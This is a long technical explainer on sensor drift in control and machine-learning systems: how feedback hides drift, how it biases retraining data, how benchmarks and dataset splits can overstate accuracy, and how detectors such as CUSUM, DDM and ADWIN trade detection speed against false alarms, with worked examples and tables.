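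Near 1,000 parts per million, it makes little difference whether the boost runs for the next 15 minutes, and the controller then decides again. The simulation's design also favoured small effects. The drift was as likely to go up as down, so its effects could cancel in the averages. The boost was also weak, so bad decisions could do little harm. Even with the true values, it reduced the share of time above the threshold only from 48.2% to 41.3%.

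When Saad Saoud smoothed the readings by replacing each one with the median of the last three, disagreement rose from 2.59% to 6.31%, probably because the median lags behind a changing level.

Sensor drift can delay an alarm. If a glucose monitor should sound below 3.9 mmol/L but reads 0.3 too high, it won't sound until the true level falls below 3.6. The wearer may sleep through the period when a snack would have been enough to raise their glucose to a safe level.

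### Feedback can hide the drift

A ventilation controller changes the air that its sensor measures next. This is feedback, and it can keep a drifting sensor's reading looking normal. To see how, suppose that a building's room temperature settles at

T = T_out + 2u

where T_out is the outdoor temperature in °C and u is the heating power in kW. The controller adjusts u until the room thermometer reads 21 °C. If it is 5 °C outdoors and the thermometer is correct, the power settles at 8 kW.

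If the room thermometer reads 1 °C too high, it shows 22 °C at 8 kW, so the controller cuts the power until the reading returns to 21 °C. By then the power is 7.5 kW and the room is at 20 °C. If the offset built up over ten months, the controller would cut the power by 0.05 kW a month and the reading would hardly move from 21 °C, so anyone watching the reading would think the room was well controlled.

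The lower power is a clue, but a mild day has the same effect:

| Outdoor temperature | Room thermometer | Reading | Heating power | True room temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 °C | Correct | 21 °C | 8 kW | 21 °C |
| 5 °C | Reads 1 °C too high | 21 °C | 7.5 kW | 20 °C |
| 6 °C | Correct | 21 °C | 7.5 kW | 21 °C |

For any offset b in the room thermometer, the power settles at

u = (21 − b − T_out) / 2

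The offset and the outdoor temperature appear only as a sum, so separating them requires another measurement in addition to the reading and the power, such as one from a second thermometer.

An offset of 1 °C is large for a good thermostat but plausible. *Humidity-Aware Model Predictive Control for Residential Air Conditioning* (2024), a field study in a house, gives the typical accuracy of high-end models as ±0.5 °C. With the air conditioning off overnight, the thermostat in that house showed an almost constant temperature while readings from other sensors changed by a couple of degrees. This happened because the thermostat responded slowly in still air, not because it had drifted, but the steady reading was just as misleading.

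Feedback corrects errors in parts of a system other than the sensor it relies on. Suppose the controller has no room thermometer and sets the power u from an outdoor thermometer, using u = (21 − reading)/2. If the outdoor thermometer reads 1 °C too high, the room settles at 20 °C. If the owner adds feedback from a correct room thermometer, the controller raises the power until the room reaches 21 °C, despite the outdoor error. The sensor inside the feedback loop therefore needs the most careful checking.

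Wastewater plants often have one control loop inside another. Blowers supply the oxygen that bacteria need to convert ammonium. An outer controller compares the ammonium reading with its target and sets a target for dissolved oxygen. Inner controllers then adjust the airflow to meet the oxygen target. In *Sensor bias impact on efficient aeration control during diurnal load variations*, Samuelsson, Olsson and colleagues (2021) simulated part of the Henriksdal plant in Stockholm with constant offsets in its sensors. They used 57 selected combinations of offsets and inflow patterns because the full set would have had 2,187.

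Ammonium sensors that read 1 mg/L too low, suspended-solids sensors that read 500 mg/L too low, and swings in the inflow reduced the ammonium converted per unit of aeration by 7% to 25%. Total nitrogen removal changed less. Whether a sensor read too high or too low was critical, and the same offset could help the plant meet one aim while hurting another.

The direction of a sensor's error is hard to guess from its cause. Samuelsson and colleagues report from earlier work that an electrochemical oxygen sensor read about 1 mg/L too low after a month of biofilm growth without manual cleaning, while an optical sensor read about 1 mg/L too high after 14 days with only automatic air cleaning. An inner control loop would supply too much air with the fouled electrochemical sensor and too little with the optical one.

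The outer loop can compensate by changing the oxygen target, but in the simulation the target had to stay between 1.0 and 3.8 mg/L. Suppose the bacteria need 1.5 mg/L of oxygen and every oxygen sensor reads 1 mg/L too low. The target would have to fall to 0.5 mg/L, but the controller can't set it below 1.0, so the true level stays at 2.0 mg/L and the plant wastes air. Samuelsson and colleagues suggest allowing for the expected direction of drift when setting such limits.

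### Effects on later training data

Operators may retrain a model on recent records, and by then the system's own actions have helped to shape those records. In the heating example, the faulty room thermometer produces records in which 7.5 kW seems to hold the room at 21 °C on a 5 °C day. The heat meter is accurate, but the label is wrong, because it should be the heat needed for 21 °C and the room was at 20 °C. A model trained on a winter of such records learns

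u = (20 − T_out) / 2

and predicts 0.5 kW too little at every outdoor temperature in the heating season. Replacing the thermometer doesn't repair the model, which has already learned the error.

Good control can also lead to a wrong model, even when every sensor is accurate. If the controller always holds the room at 21 °C, the records show 21 °C whether the heating runs at 5, 8 or 12 kW. A model trained on them to predict room temperature from heating power would learn no relation, although each kilowatt adds 2 °C. Adding the outdoor temperature as an input doesn't help, because "T is always 21" fits the records as well as the true relation, T = T_out + 2u, where T_out is the outdoor temperature and u is the heating power in kilowatts. To learn how the building responds, an engineer has to let the room temperature vary for a while.

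Acting on a model's correct warnings can also bias later training data, because the prevented failures don't appear in it. Suppose 100 pumps vibrate strongly and 60 of them would fail within a month without replacement. A model flags 90 of the 100, a crew replaces those before they fail, and 6 of the other 10 fail. If nobody records the replacements, the data show 6 failures among 100 strongly vibrating pumps. A model trained on them would put the risk at 6% instead of 60%, and a crew that relied on it would stop replacing pumps.

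The harm from faulty training records depends partly on what was happening when the fault occurred. Abhilash Singh, Vidhi Singh and Kumar Gaurav tested this in *Noise Magnitude Alone Does Not Explain Model Failure* (2026), using a neural network that predicts moisture deeper in the soil from a sensor 5 cm down. According to *AI Models Falter When Soil Moisture Changes Matter Most* (Critical Zone News, 2026), they used hourly data from 21 stations in five countries and put errors into the training data either at critical moments, such as the arrival of rain on dry soil, or at an equal number of ordinary ones. They then retrained the network and tested it on other observations.

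The largest systematic bias tested raised the prediction error at the shallowest predicted depth by a median of 127.7% when it occurred at critical moments and 7.4% when it occurred at ordinary ones. Smaller errors, at 10% of the input scale, made the network less accurate than a reference model in 64.3% of cases when they occurred at critical moments and in 13.5% when they occurred at ordinary ones. The reference model was trained on 70% of the available record.

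The effect of an error therefore depends on the physical state in which it enters as well as its size. Part of this contrast is expected, because the team had found in earlier work that models learn most from critical moments, so errors in that data should do the most harm. The experiment covered only one family of models and, as Critical Zone News points out, did not involve a live forecasting system with faulty sensors. A frozen model that receives drifted readings might show a different pattern.

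The effect of input errors also depends on which quantity the model predicts. Using another type of model, Singh, Singh and Gaurav (2026) found in *Diffusion-Based Physics-Aware Modeling of Subsurface Soil Moisture* that noise in the surface readings harmed predictions most at a depth of 20 cm and less at greater depths.

For a heating model, the critical periods are probably the rare cold snaps. The training data may include only a few dozen hours at −15 °C, and a thermometer that ices up in hard frost would corrupt the readings from those hours even though its average error over the winter stayed small.

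## How much accuracy do models lose, and how far can the tests be trusted?

Some researchers measure how much accuracy models lose to drift by adding artificial faults to clean sensor records, which is inexpensive and lets them keep track of the correct answers. Others run real sensors for months or years and test a model on the later readings. Both kinds of test can be misleading, and in one popular set of recordings, drift made models look far more accurate than they were.

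### Forecasting with artificial faults

*Quantifying Robustness* (Windmann, Boschmann and colleagues, 2025) compared nine types of forecasting model on six datasets. The data came from electricity customers, power transformers (at two time resolutions), a water-circulation test rig, a scaled-down water treatment plant and a German water supply. Each model took 90 time steps of readings and forecast the next 30. The team trained more than 10,000 models to find good settings, then tested the best ones on a period that the training data did not cover.

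They repeated the test with ten kinds of disturbance, each affecting 10% of the sensors. Four changed the values by adding a constant offset (their version of drift), shrinking the signal, adding random noise or inserting a single spike. Others froze a sensor, removed a stretch of data, or made the sampling faster or slower. The last two applied only to sensors with discrete states, such as on and off, and put them into an invalid state or made them flip between valid ones.

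The robustness score compares a model's error with and without each disturbance. For disturbance d, with a severity s that runs from 0 to 1,

R_d = E[ ∫₀¹ (clean error + ε) / (error at severity s + ε) ds ]

where E is an average over test samples and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A model that the disturbance doesn't affect scores 1. The overall score multiplies the ten results:

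R = R_1 · R_2 · … · R_10

One total failure therefore pulls the score close to zero, and small losses compound. Ten results of 0.95 give 0.60.

| Model | Type | Test error | Robustness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DLinear | Linear | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Informer | Attention | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| Transformer | Attention | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| RIMs | Recurrent, modular | 0.39 | 0.59 |
| MLP | Plain neural network | 0.39 | 0.46 |
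| TCN | Convolutional | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| GRU | Recurrent | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| LSTM | Recurrent | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| Mamba | State-space | 0.72 | 0.52 |

These are averages over the six datasets. The errors are mean squared errors on data rescaled so that each sensor has a variance of 1 in the training period. DLinear had the lowest error but the lowest robustness. The recurrent networks, which read a series one step at a time and keep a memory of earlier steps, had the highest robustness scores. Windmann and colleagues conclude that simple linear models are often more accurate than complex ones but less robust.

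Part of this pattern arises because the score measures each model's error relative to its own clean error, so the same added error lowers the score less for a model that forecasts badly to begin with. If every disturbance added 0.03 to the error of both DLinear and LSTM, DLinear's error would rise from 0.26 to 0.29, and its score over ten disturbances would be 0.34. LSTM's error would rise from 0.50 to 0.53, and its score would be 0.56.

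The actual scores are further apart than that, so DLinear's error probably rose more in absolute terms as well. But its forecasts seem to have remained more accurate than LSTM's. If each model's loss were the same under all ten disturbances, DLinear's score of 0.28 would mean its error rose to about 0.30, and LSTM's score of 0.64 would mean its error rose to about 0.52. This conversion is rough, because the published scores are averages of ratios over many samples and six datasets. Still, an engineer who chose LSTM for its robustness score might well get worse forecasts, even with faulty sensors.

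The paper's text describes Mamba's robustness as poor, but its table ranks Mamba fourth of nine, above both attention models, which the text describes as moderately robust. Mamba also had by far the largest clean error, and dividing by that error may explain much of its fairly high score.

The scores also vary widely between datasets, with a standard deviation of 0.25 for DLinear and 0.34 for LSTM. The gap between those two models is about twice its standard error, assuming their results are independent. Smaller gaps, such as the one between LSTM and GRU, could easily reverse with six other datasets. The overall score is weak evidence about drift, since drift is one of ten disturbances and missing data did the most harm.

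A second benchmark, *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues, 2026), reports each model's error on clean data, its error under the worst of eight faults, and the ratio between the two, so readers can see the denominator as well as the ratio. The faults were also harsher than those in the first benchmark and affected up to half of the sensors. The results for DLinear and GRU show why the separate figures matter.

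| Dataset | Model | Clean error | Error under worst fault | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing air quality | DLinear | 0.329 | 0.536 | 1.63 |
| | GRU | 0.281 | 0.352 | 1.25 |
| Wind turbine | DLinear | 0.340 | 0.428 | 1.26 |
| | GRU | 0.346 | 0.368 | 1.06 |
| Power transformer | DLinear | 0.438 | 0.548 | 1.25 |
| | GRU | 0.664 | 0.707 | 1.06 |
| Road traffic | DLinear | 0.684 | 0.806 | 1.18 |
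| | GRU | 0.726 | 0.932 | 1.28 |

On the transformer data, GRU has the better ratio but much worse forecasts, as the arithmetic above would suggest. On the air-quality and turbine data, its advantage is real because its error under faults is also lower. On the traffic data, DLinear is better on all three figures. So the 2025 finding about recurrent networks holds for only some of the systems.

Two models of the same type can also respond very differently to faults. Windmann and colleagues trained PatchTST, an attention model, three times on the Beijing data, each time with a new random search for good settings. The errors on clean data were almost identical, between 0.330 and 0.338, so nobody could have used them to predict how each model would handle faults. The worst fault multiplied the error by about 1.4 in two of the runs and by 3.5 in the third, where the search had chosen a larger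 network that reacted badly to spikes.

Both benchmarks simulate drift as an offset that stays constant throughout the input window. This is a fair approximation of slow drift, since the 96 hourly readings in the 2026 version cover only four days. The size of the offset is harder to defend, because the researchers capped it at 0.75 standard deviations in the 2026 benchmark mainly so that they could compare datasets. An offset was the worst fault in only 3 of 28 combinations of model and dataset, and a weakened signal was the worst in 2 more, but a higher limit could change that ranking. Windmann and colleagues say that a real system needs checks against its own recorded faults.

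### Three years of ageing gas sensors

The 36-month dataset on which Landers tested directional smoothing contains real sensor ageing. *Chemical gas sensor array dataset* (Fonollosa, Rodríguez-Luján and Huerta, 2015) describes how a group at the University of California, San Diego, recorded it. The group put 16 metal-oxide sensors in a sealed 60 ml chamber. A computer passed clean dry air over them for 50 seconds, then one of six gases, in random order, for 100 seconds, then clean air again for 200 seconds. Software reduced each sensor's response to eight numbers, such as the size of the change in resistance and measures of how it rose and fell. The task is to identify the gas from the resulting 128 numbers.

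The 13,910 measurements are divided into ten batches in order of time, from months 1 and 2 (batch 1) to month 36 (batch 10). The task is easy within a single batch. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Gas Sensor Array Drift Dataset* (2012) page reports that, for batches 1 to 9, a classifier was right in 98.9% to 100% of cases when it repeatedly trained on nine-tenths of a batch and identified the rest.

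Without updates, models do far worse on the last batch. In *Detecting Gas Vapor Leaks Using Uncalibrated Sensors* (2019), several models trained only on batches 1 and 2 had accuracies from 39.7% to 54.3% on batch 10, where guessing would give 16.7%. Landers's model without a penalty did little better, at 57.6%, on an easier version of the task.

The mix of gases also changed, so drift does not account for the whole fall in accuracy. Toluene makes up about 5% of the measurements in batches 1 and 2 (79 of 1,689) but a sixth of batch 10. This change in class proportions is called label shift. Misclassifying every toluene sample in batch 10 would lower accuracy by only 17 percentage points, and the fall is about 45 points or more, so most of it is probably drift.

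It is unclear how fast other gas sensors would decline. *Using context to adapt to sensor drift* (2020) reports that the sensors were also exposed to other chemicals between batches, which added to the contamination. There are no measurements from months 31 to 35, so the data cannot show whether the sensors changed steadily before batch 10 or all at once. The time scale is also unclear, because the repository dates the recordings from January 2007 to February 2011, a span of 50 months.

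Splitting the same data differently gives a much smaller loss of accuracy. *Feature Space Novelty Detection for Open-Set Recognition of Root-Pathogen Volatiles* (2026) reports accuracy between 85% and 89% when models were trained on nine batches and identified gases in the remaining one, with each of the ten batches used as the test in turn. The comparison isn't exact, because these models had more training data and only five gases to tell apart, and most of the test batches came earlier than batch 10. But in nine of the ten tests, the training data included measurements made after the test batch, which a deployed model never has.

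### Naming a gas before its release

Alexander Vergara, who led the work on the 36-month dataset, also recorded gases in a wind tunnel over 16 months with several colleagues. This second dataset has 18,000 recordings from 72 metal-oxide sensors, covering ten gases and many combinations of wind speed, heater voltage and distance from the source. Each recording lasts 260 seconds, with gas flowing from second 20 to second 200. At least 17 publications tested gas classifiers on this dataset, often with excellent results.

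Dennler, Rastogi and colleagues (2021), in *Drift in a Popular Metal Oxide Sensor Dataset Reveals Limitations*, traced the good results to the order of the trials. One of them, Jordi Fonollosa, had helped make the dataset. The original description could be read to mean that the experimenters chose the gas at random before each trial. But the recording times in the file names show that they tested one gas at a time, in blocks that were often weeks apart.

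Meanwhile, the sensors' baseline, their resistance in clean air, was drifting. Each block therefore had its own typical baseline as well as its own gas, so a classifier could learn to recognize the block from its baseline. A random split makes this easy because almost every test trial has neighbours from the same block in the training data.

To measure the effect, Dennler and colleagues trained a linear classifier on tenth-of-a-second slices of the recordings from a random 80% of the trials and tested it on the rest. On the first slice, 20 seconds before any gas entered the tunnel, the classifier identified the correct gas out of ten in 94.3% of trials.

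The standard remedy is to subtract each sensor's starting value from the rest of its recording. This necessarily removed all the information from the first slice, but five seconds into the recording, well before the gas release, accuracy was already clearly above chance. The sensors also drifted slightly within each trial, in a pattern that differed between blocks.

Dennler and colleagues then looked for the part of the dataset that drift had affected least. They kept three gases recorded close together in time (methanol, ethylene and butanol), removed the sensor that drifted most, and used a group of sensors with a steadier baseline. On the raw readings, the classifier reached about 75% accuracy before the gas release and hardly improved afterwards, so the gas made almost no difference. After they subtracted the starting values, accuracy stayed just above the chance level of 33.3% until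 the release, then rose slowly to a little over 60%.

That last figure is the most believable of the set, since the classifier did well only once there was gas to detect. But the drop from nearly 100% to 60% is not an exact measure of how much drift had inflated the earlier results, because the chosen sensors stood slightly to one side of the gas plume and probably received less gas, which would also lower accuracy.

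### A breath test in two clinics

Clinics can have the same problem, because patients with one disease often arrive in the same weeks. In *Breath-Dx*, Poddiakov, Kruzhilov and colleagues (2026) used an electronic nose with 17 metal-oxide channels to analyse breath samples from 1,234 people at two Russian clinical sites over 13 weeks. They trained models to recognize healthy people and eight diseases, and measured performance by AUC. This is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random person with the condition than to a random person without it, so guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

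AUC fell by roughly 0.05 to 0.12 on average when the training and test data came from separate weeks instead of being mixed at random. The best model for lung cancer went from 0.81 to 0.75, and the best for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease from 0.83 to 0.77. These losses are smaller than those on the 36-month gas dataset, but the sensors had only 13 weeks to drift, and an AUC of 0.81 has much less room to fall than an accuracy near 100%.

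The sensors changed measurably in that time. Another model, relying mainly on the baseline, estimated the day of each measurement, from 1 to 71, with a median error of two to three days. The team describes no separate test data for this model, so its error on new samples may be larger. All the tuberculosis patients came in the last two weeks, when the only other participants were healthy. With a random split, a model could therefore diagnose tuberculosis largely by estimating the date.

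A plain logistic regression on the raw signals scored 0.302 for fatty liver disease when the test weeks were separate from the training weeks. Random guessing would score about 0.5, so the model had probably learned a pattern, perhaps linked to the date, that was reversed in the test weeks.

Tuberculosis was the only condition whose test data all came after its training data. For diabetes, the test data came from weeks 1 to 3 and the training data from weeks 4 to 13. The patients may also have differed from week to week, so the fall in AUC may reflect changes in the people tested as well as sensor drift.

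### What a sound test needs

A test of drift should train the model on earlier readings and test it on later ones, because a deployed model is used on readings taken after its training data. A random split puts near-copies of the test conditions into the training data, and holding out a period from the middle lets the model train on readings taken after the test period.

The order of recording has to be random too. If each gas is recorded in its own block, splitting the data by time doesn't help, because some gases would appear only in the training data and others only in the test data. Where random order is impractical, Dennler and colleagues recommend recording several batches under each set of conditions, at different times, and splitting between batches. They also advise measuring a reference gas at short intervals, to show how far the sensors have drifted, and logging the temperature,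 humidity and exact time. Their own method makes a good routine check. If a classifier can identify the gas from readings taken before the exposure, it is relying on something other than the gas.

Finally, the tests should use real ageing, or at least artificial faults that match recorded ones in size and shape. Windmann and colleagues suggest field studies that rank models under simulated faults and again under faults recorded in the same system. For factories and vehicles, such studies would show whether the artificial benchmarks help in choosing a model.

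Wörner, Eimler and Pein-Hackelbusch (2025), in *Long-term drift behavior in metal oxide gas sensor arrays*, published a dataset that meets most of these requirements. They made 700 recordings with a commercial 62-sensor electronic nose on 39 days over a year. The samples were a weak ethanol solution, and the same solution with diacetyl or 2-phenylethanol added at two concentrations each. The sensors aged considerably over the year. The standard deviation of a sensor's baseline was between 26% and 41% of its mean, compared with about 1% or less within a day.

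Every substance appears on every day, so the date doesn't reveal the substance and the data can be split by time. *LDAC-Net* (2026) already does this, training on the earliest days and testing on the latest. The files also contain the raw readings with times, temperature and humidity, so anyone can test whether the clean-air phase before each sample reveals the substance. The 36-month dataset doesn't allow this check because its makers released only the processed numbers.

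However, all the data come from one device in a laboratory, with a day of clean air before each session. The sensors are also nanowires that work under ultraviolet light and may age differently from ordinary heated films.

The fixed order of recording is a more serious weakness. Wörner and colleagues used the same order every day so that only long-term drift would vary between days. Each day starts with three 20-minute recordings of ethanol and ends, five hours later, with three of strong 2-phenylethanol. A model could therefore identify the substance from anything that follows a daily pattern, such as slow warming or traces of the previous sample. A time-ordered split does not help, because the pattern is the same on training and test days.

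The daily sequence includes the same ethanol solution twice, as samples 1 to 3 and as samples 10 to 12. If a classifier can tell the two sets apart on later days, it is picking up the time of day or the residue of earlier samples.

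## How is drift detected when the correct answers are known?

If an operator learns the correct answer after each prediction, a lasting change in the model's errors is a direct sign of drift. For the heated building, the heat meter supplies the answer an hour later, and the error is the metered heat minus the predicted heat.

In most physical systems, the correct answers arrive late or cover only some cases. At a wastewater plant, a technician takes a sample and a laboratory measures its ammonium, perhaps a day later. Predictions of pump failure can be checked only after the pumps have failed or kept running. If boiler inspectors open only the boilers that a model has flagged, their records will show its false alarms but few of the faults it missed.

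For an air-quality sensor, the label may come from a reference instrument that a technician brings for a few days. The technician can also recalibrate the sensor during the visit. Such comparisons are scarce. Only about 1% of the PurpleAir sensors that deSouza and colleagues studied had a government monitor close enough for one.

### CUSUM

CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", is a method from 1950s factory quality control. It adds up errors after subtracting an allowance from each, and it resets the total to zero whenever the total would become negative:

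C_n = max(0, C_{n−1} + z_n − k), starting from C_0 = 0

Here z_n is the latest error, measured from its usual mean in units of its usual standard deviation, and k is the allowance. The alarm sounds when C_n exceeds a threshold, h. In normal operation the average step is −k, so C_n stays near zero. If the mean error rises by more than k, C_n climbs. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, recommends setting k to half the shift the operator wants to detect.

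Suppose the heating model's daily errors average zero with a standard deviation of 1 kW. On day 6 the outdoor thermometer starts to read 2 °C too high, which lowers each prediction by 1 kW and so raises the average error to 1 kW. With k = 0.5 and h = 4, the calculation might go like this:

| Day | Error (kW) | Error minus 0.5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.8 | −1.3 | 0 |
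| 3 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 4 | −0.4 | −0.9 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 6 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 7 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| 8 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| 9 | 0.1 | −0.4 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 3.1 |
| 11 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 3.4 |
| 12 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 4.6 (alarm) |
| 13 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 5.3 |

No single error here is remarkable, since the largest, 1.9 kW, is less than two standard deviations from zero. The total also dates the change roughly to day 6, when it began to climb from zero. Dividing the total by the length of the climb and adding back the allowance gives the size of the change: 0.5 + 4.6/7, or about 1.2 kW.

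This version detects only a rise in the error. A thermometer can drift either way, so operators usually run a second total, with the sign of the error reversed, to detect falls.

### The price of a faster alarm

A lower threshold gives earlier alarms and more false ones. SAS, a statistical software company, publishes a table of the average number of observations before an alarm. These are its figures for a one-sided CUSUM with k = 0.5, where the shifts are in standard deviations:

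| Threshold h | No shift (false alarm) | Shift of 0.25 | Shift of 0.5 | Shift of 1 | Shift of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 118 | 39 | 17 | 6.4 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 335 | 77 | 27 | 8.4 | 3.3 |
| 5 | 931 | 142 | 38 | 10.4 | 4.0 |
| 6 | 2,553 | 251 | 51 | 12.4 | 4.7 |

With one error a day and h = 4, the building's operator would get a false alarm about every 11 months and would take 8.4 days on average to detect the 1 kW shift. Raising h to 5 lengthens the time between false alarms to about two and a half years and adds only two days to the detection delay. That is worthwhile for a shift of this size, but for a shift of 0.25, the same change adds 65 days.

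The bargain arises because the time to a false alarm grows exponentially with h, while the delay for a shift larger than k grows roughly in a straight line. Bourazas gives an approximation for the first:

time to false alarm ≈ (e^{2k(h + 1.166)} − 2k(h + 1.166) − 1) / (2k²)

For k = 0.5 and h = 4 it gives 338, close to the 335 in the table. Adding a second running total to detect falls halves the time to a false alarm.

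The simplest alternative is to raise an alarm whenever a single error is more than three standard deviations from the mean. According to *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a chapter on quality control, this rule takes 44 observations on average to catch a shift of one standard deviation, compared with 10.4 for a two-sided CUSUM with h = 5. For a shift of three standard deviations, the simple rule is slightly faster (2.0 observations compared with 2.6), so engineers often run both. The chapter also describes restarting the totals at h/2 instead of zero after a repair. If the repair failed to remove the 1 kW shift, the CUSUM then detects it after 6.4 observations on average.

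### The Drift Detection Method

The Drift Detection Method, or DDM, works on predictions that are simply right or wrong. (The heating model could count as wrong whenever it misses by more than 2 kW.) After i predictions, let p_i be the share that were wrong. Its standard error is

s_i = √(p_i(1 − p_i)/i)

The program stores p_min and s_min, the values at the point where p_i + s_i was lowest. It then applies two limits:

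warning: p_i + s_i ≥ p_min + 2·s_min

drift: p_i + s_i ≥ p_min + 3·s_min

After a warning, the program starts saving recent examples. If drift follows, it trains a new model on them and resets the statistics.

Suppose the model has been wrong in 10% of 400 predictions, so that s is 0.015 and the drift limit is 0.145. If the error rate then doubles to 20%, and errors arrive at exactly that rate, the alarm takes about 180 more predictions. If the same change comes after 4,000 predictions, the alarm takes about 420. The alarm is slower after a long stable period because p_i averages over every prediction since the last reset, which dilutes the new errors.

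### ADWIN

Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, avoid this dilution by letting the data set the length of the memory. Their method, ADWIN, keeps a window of recent errors, each between 0 and 1, and tries many ways of cutting it into an older part with n_0 errors and a newer part with n_1. If the two averages differ by more than a bound ε, it raises an alarm and drops old errors from the window. The basic bound is

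ε = √( (1/(2m)) · ln(4n/δ) )

where n = n_0 + n_1 and 1/m = 1/n_0 + 1/n_1. The setting δ limits the probability of a false alarm at each step.

With δ = 0.002 and 10,000 past predictions at a 10% error rate, a rise to 20% exceeds the bound after about 920 new predictions. A version that also uses the variance of the errors needs about 520. Both numbers are larger than DDM's because the guarantee has to hold for any cut of the window. The number of labels needed also grows with the inverse square of the change, so a rise half as large takes roughly four times as many.

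### Slow drift and moving baselines

The examples so far involve a sudden change, but most sensors drift slowly. Suppose the thermometer's offset grows steadily by 2 °C a year, so that the heating model's average error grows by 1 kW a year. The average error will have shifted by 0.25 kW after three months and 0.5 kW after six. Based on the table, a CUSUM that compares each error with the original mean will probably raise an alarm within the first six months.

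Suppose the operator compares each error with the average of the previous 30 days, a common way to allow for changing seasons. That average lags about 15 days behind the drift, and the error grows by only 0.04 kW in that time. The gap stays at 0.04 kW however long the drift lasts, far below the allowance of 0.5. A fixed baseline avoids this problem, but the alarm will sound every January if the model always does worse in January. Comparing each month with the same month in the first year would handle both problems, though it requires a year of trustworthy records.

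ADWIN keeps its record of past errors until it finds a change, so it doesn't miss slow drift in quite this way, but it still needs many labels. If a model's error rate starts at 10% and rises by ten percentage points a year, and one label arrives each day, the difference in error rate between the two halves of the window takes a little over three years to exceed the basic bound. By then the model is wrong about 42% of the time.

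A model that keeps learning can also hide drift. In *The Blind Spot Paradox*, Minato, Popineau and colleagues (2026) tested this with an Adaptive Random Forest, a group of decision trees that learns from every new label and replaces trees that perform badly. They monitored its errors with the Page-Hinkley test, a close relative of CUSUM, on 1,080 simulated financial series, each containing one change. The test detected none of the changes, but it detected 932 when the model was a single tree that adapts much less.

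The forest adapted before the errors added up to the threshold. In a separate simulation, a CUSUM with a threshold of 25 caught 92% of changes that raised the error rate by 0.33 but only 4% of those that raised it by 0.50, because the forest recovered faster from the larger increase. ADWIN, which compares averages instead of accumulating evidence, detected 1,063 of the 1,080 changes with the same adaptive forest.

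A missed alarm does little harm to the forest's own predictions, which have recovered. But nobody learns that the thermometer is wrong, and a frost-protection pump may rely on the same thermometer. Minato and colleagues also tried a forest that does not replace its trees, and the Page-Hinkley test then caught 913 of the changes. After a severe simulated change, however, this forest was right about 75% of the time, compared with 98% for the adaptive one. An operator could instead keep a frozen copy of the model only for monitoring and let another copy adapt.

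### Late, rare and selective labels

The run lengths in the table are measured in labels, so the delay in days depends on how often labels arrive. With h = 4, a shift of one standard deviation takes 8.4 labels on average to detect. For weekly laboratory samples that is about two months, plus the laboratory's own delay. For quarterly visits by a reference instrument it is about two years, while false alarms would be 84 years apart. False alarms don't need to be that rare, so h = 2 is a more sensible choice for quarterly visits. The SAS table gives 38.6 observations to a false alarm and 4.5 to detection, or about ten years and 13 months. Averaging the many readings from one visit also helps, but less than averaging independent readings would, because they all come from the same few days of weather.

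Delay can also make the available labels unrepresentative. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) uses flight records in which the outcome is known only after landing, so long flights get their labels later than short ones. The problem is harder with a model that predicts whether a pump will fail within a month. A pump that fails can be labeled at once, but a healthy pump can be labeled only when the month is over. For predictions less than a month old, every label so far is therefore a failure, and an error rate based on those labels would be badly wrong. The operator has to wait for the full month's labels or correct for the missing ones.

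When labels arrive late, the harm to a model that learns from them depends on the kind of change. *When Does Oversampling Help?* (2026) tested several learning methods on six real data streams with delayed labels. ADWIN found 64 drifts in one stream, but each was small, and most methods still performed well with a short delay. The paper concludes that the effect of each drift on the model's decisions matters more than the number of drifts, and that some ADWIN alarms mark unimportant changes.

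### Errors that resemble their neighbours

The standard tables assume that each error is independent of the one before, which is seldom true in physical systems. A windy afternoon raises the building's heat demand for hours, so one positive error tends to follow another, and a CUSUM adds them up as if they were independent. In an example from Bourazas, a threshold meant to produce a false alarm every 200 observations produces one every 38 when the correlation between neighbouring observations is 0.5, and every 743 when it is −0.5.

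The usual remedy is to predict each error from the previous one and run the CUSUM on what is left over. This restores the false-alarm rate but weakens the signal, because the prediction soon absorbs part of the shift. With a correlation of 0.5 between successive errors, a lasting shift of one standard deviation shrinks to about 0.58 standard deviations in the leftover series. At h = 4, the average delay then rises from 8.4 observations to about 20. The table therefore understates the detection delay for sensor data with correlated errors.

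### When the label drifts

All these methods treat the label as correct. If the heat meter drifts by d and the outdoor thermometer by b, the heating model's average error shifts by

d − w·b

where w is the model's weight on outdoor temperature, −0.5 kW/°C. A meter that reads 1 kW too high produces the same shift as a thermometer that reads 2 °C too high, and the operator may replace a sound thermometer. If the thermometer reads 2 °C too high and the meter 1 kW too low, the shift is zero and no alarm sounds.

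The second case is more dangerous, and it is plausible when the same dirt or damp affects both instruments. Only checking the meter against something independent would reveal it. A visiting reference instrument that has drifted is easier to catch, because every sensor it visits will seem to have shifted in the same direction.

### Detectors on sensor data

*A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* compares 14 detectors on seven real datasets, including the 36-month gas-sensor recordings, weather records and accelerometer readings from phones in cars. The researchers shuffled each dataset to remove any existing drift, inserted one artificial change at a random point, and repeated this 50 times for each kind of change. Before testing a detector on one dataset, they tuned it on the other six. An alarm counted as correct if it came within a set number of observations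 after the change, from 500 to 2,500 depending on the dataset.

The scores below are F1 scores for sudden changes, averaged over the datasets. F1 combines precision (the share of alarms that were correct) and recall (the share of changes detected), and a perfect detector scores 1. STEPD compares recent accuracy with earlier accuracy, and SEED is similar to ADWIN but tests fewer cuts.

| Detector | High readings of one input missing | Inputs scrambled | One class rarer | One class relabelled |
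|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| DDM | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| ADWIN | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
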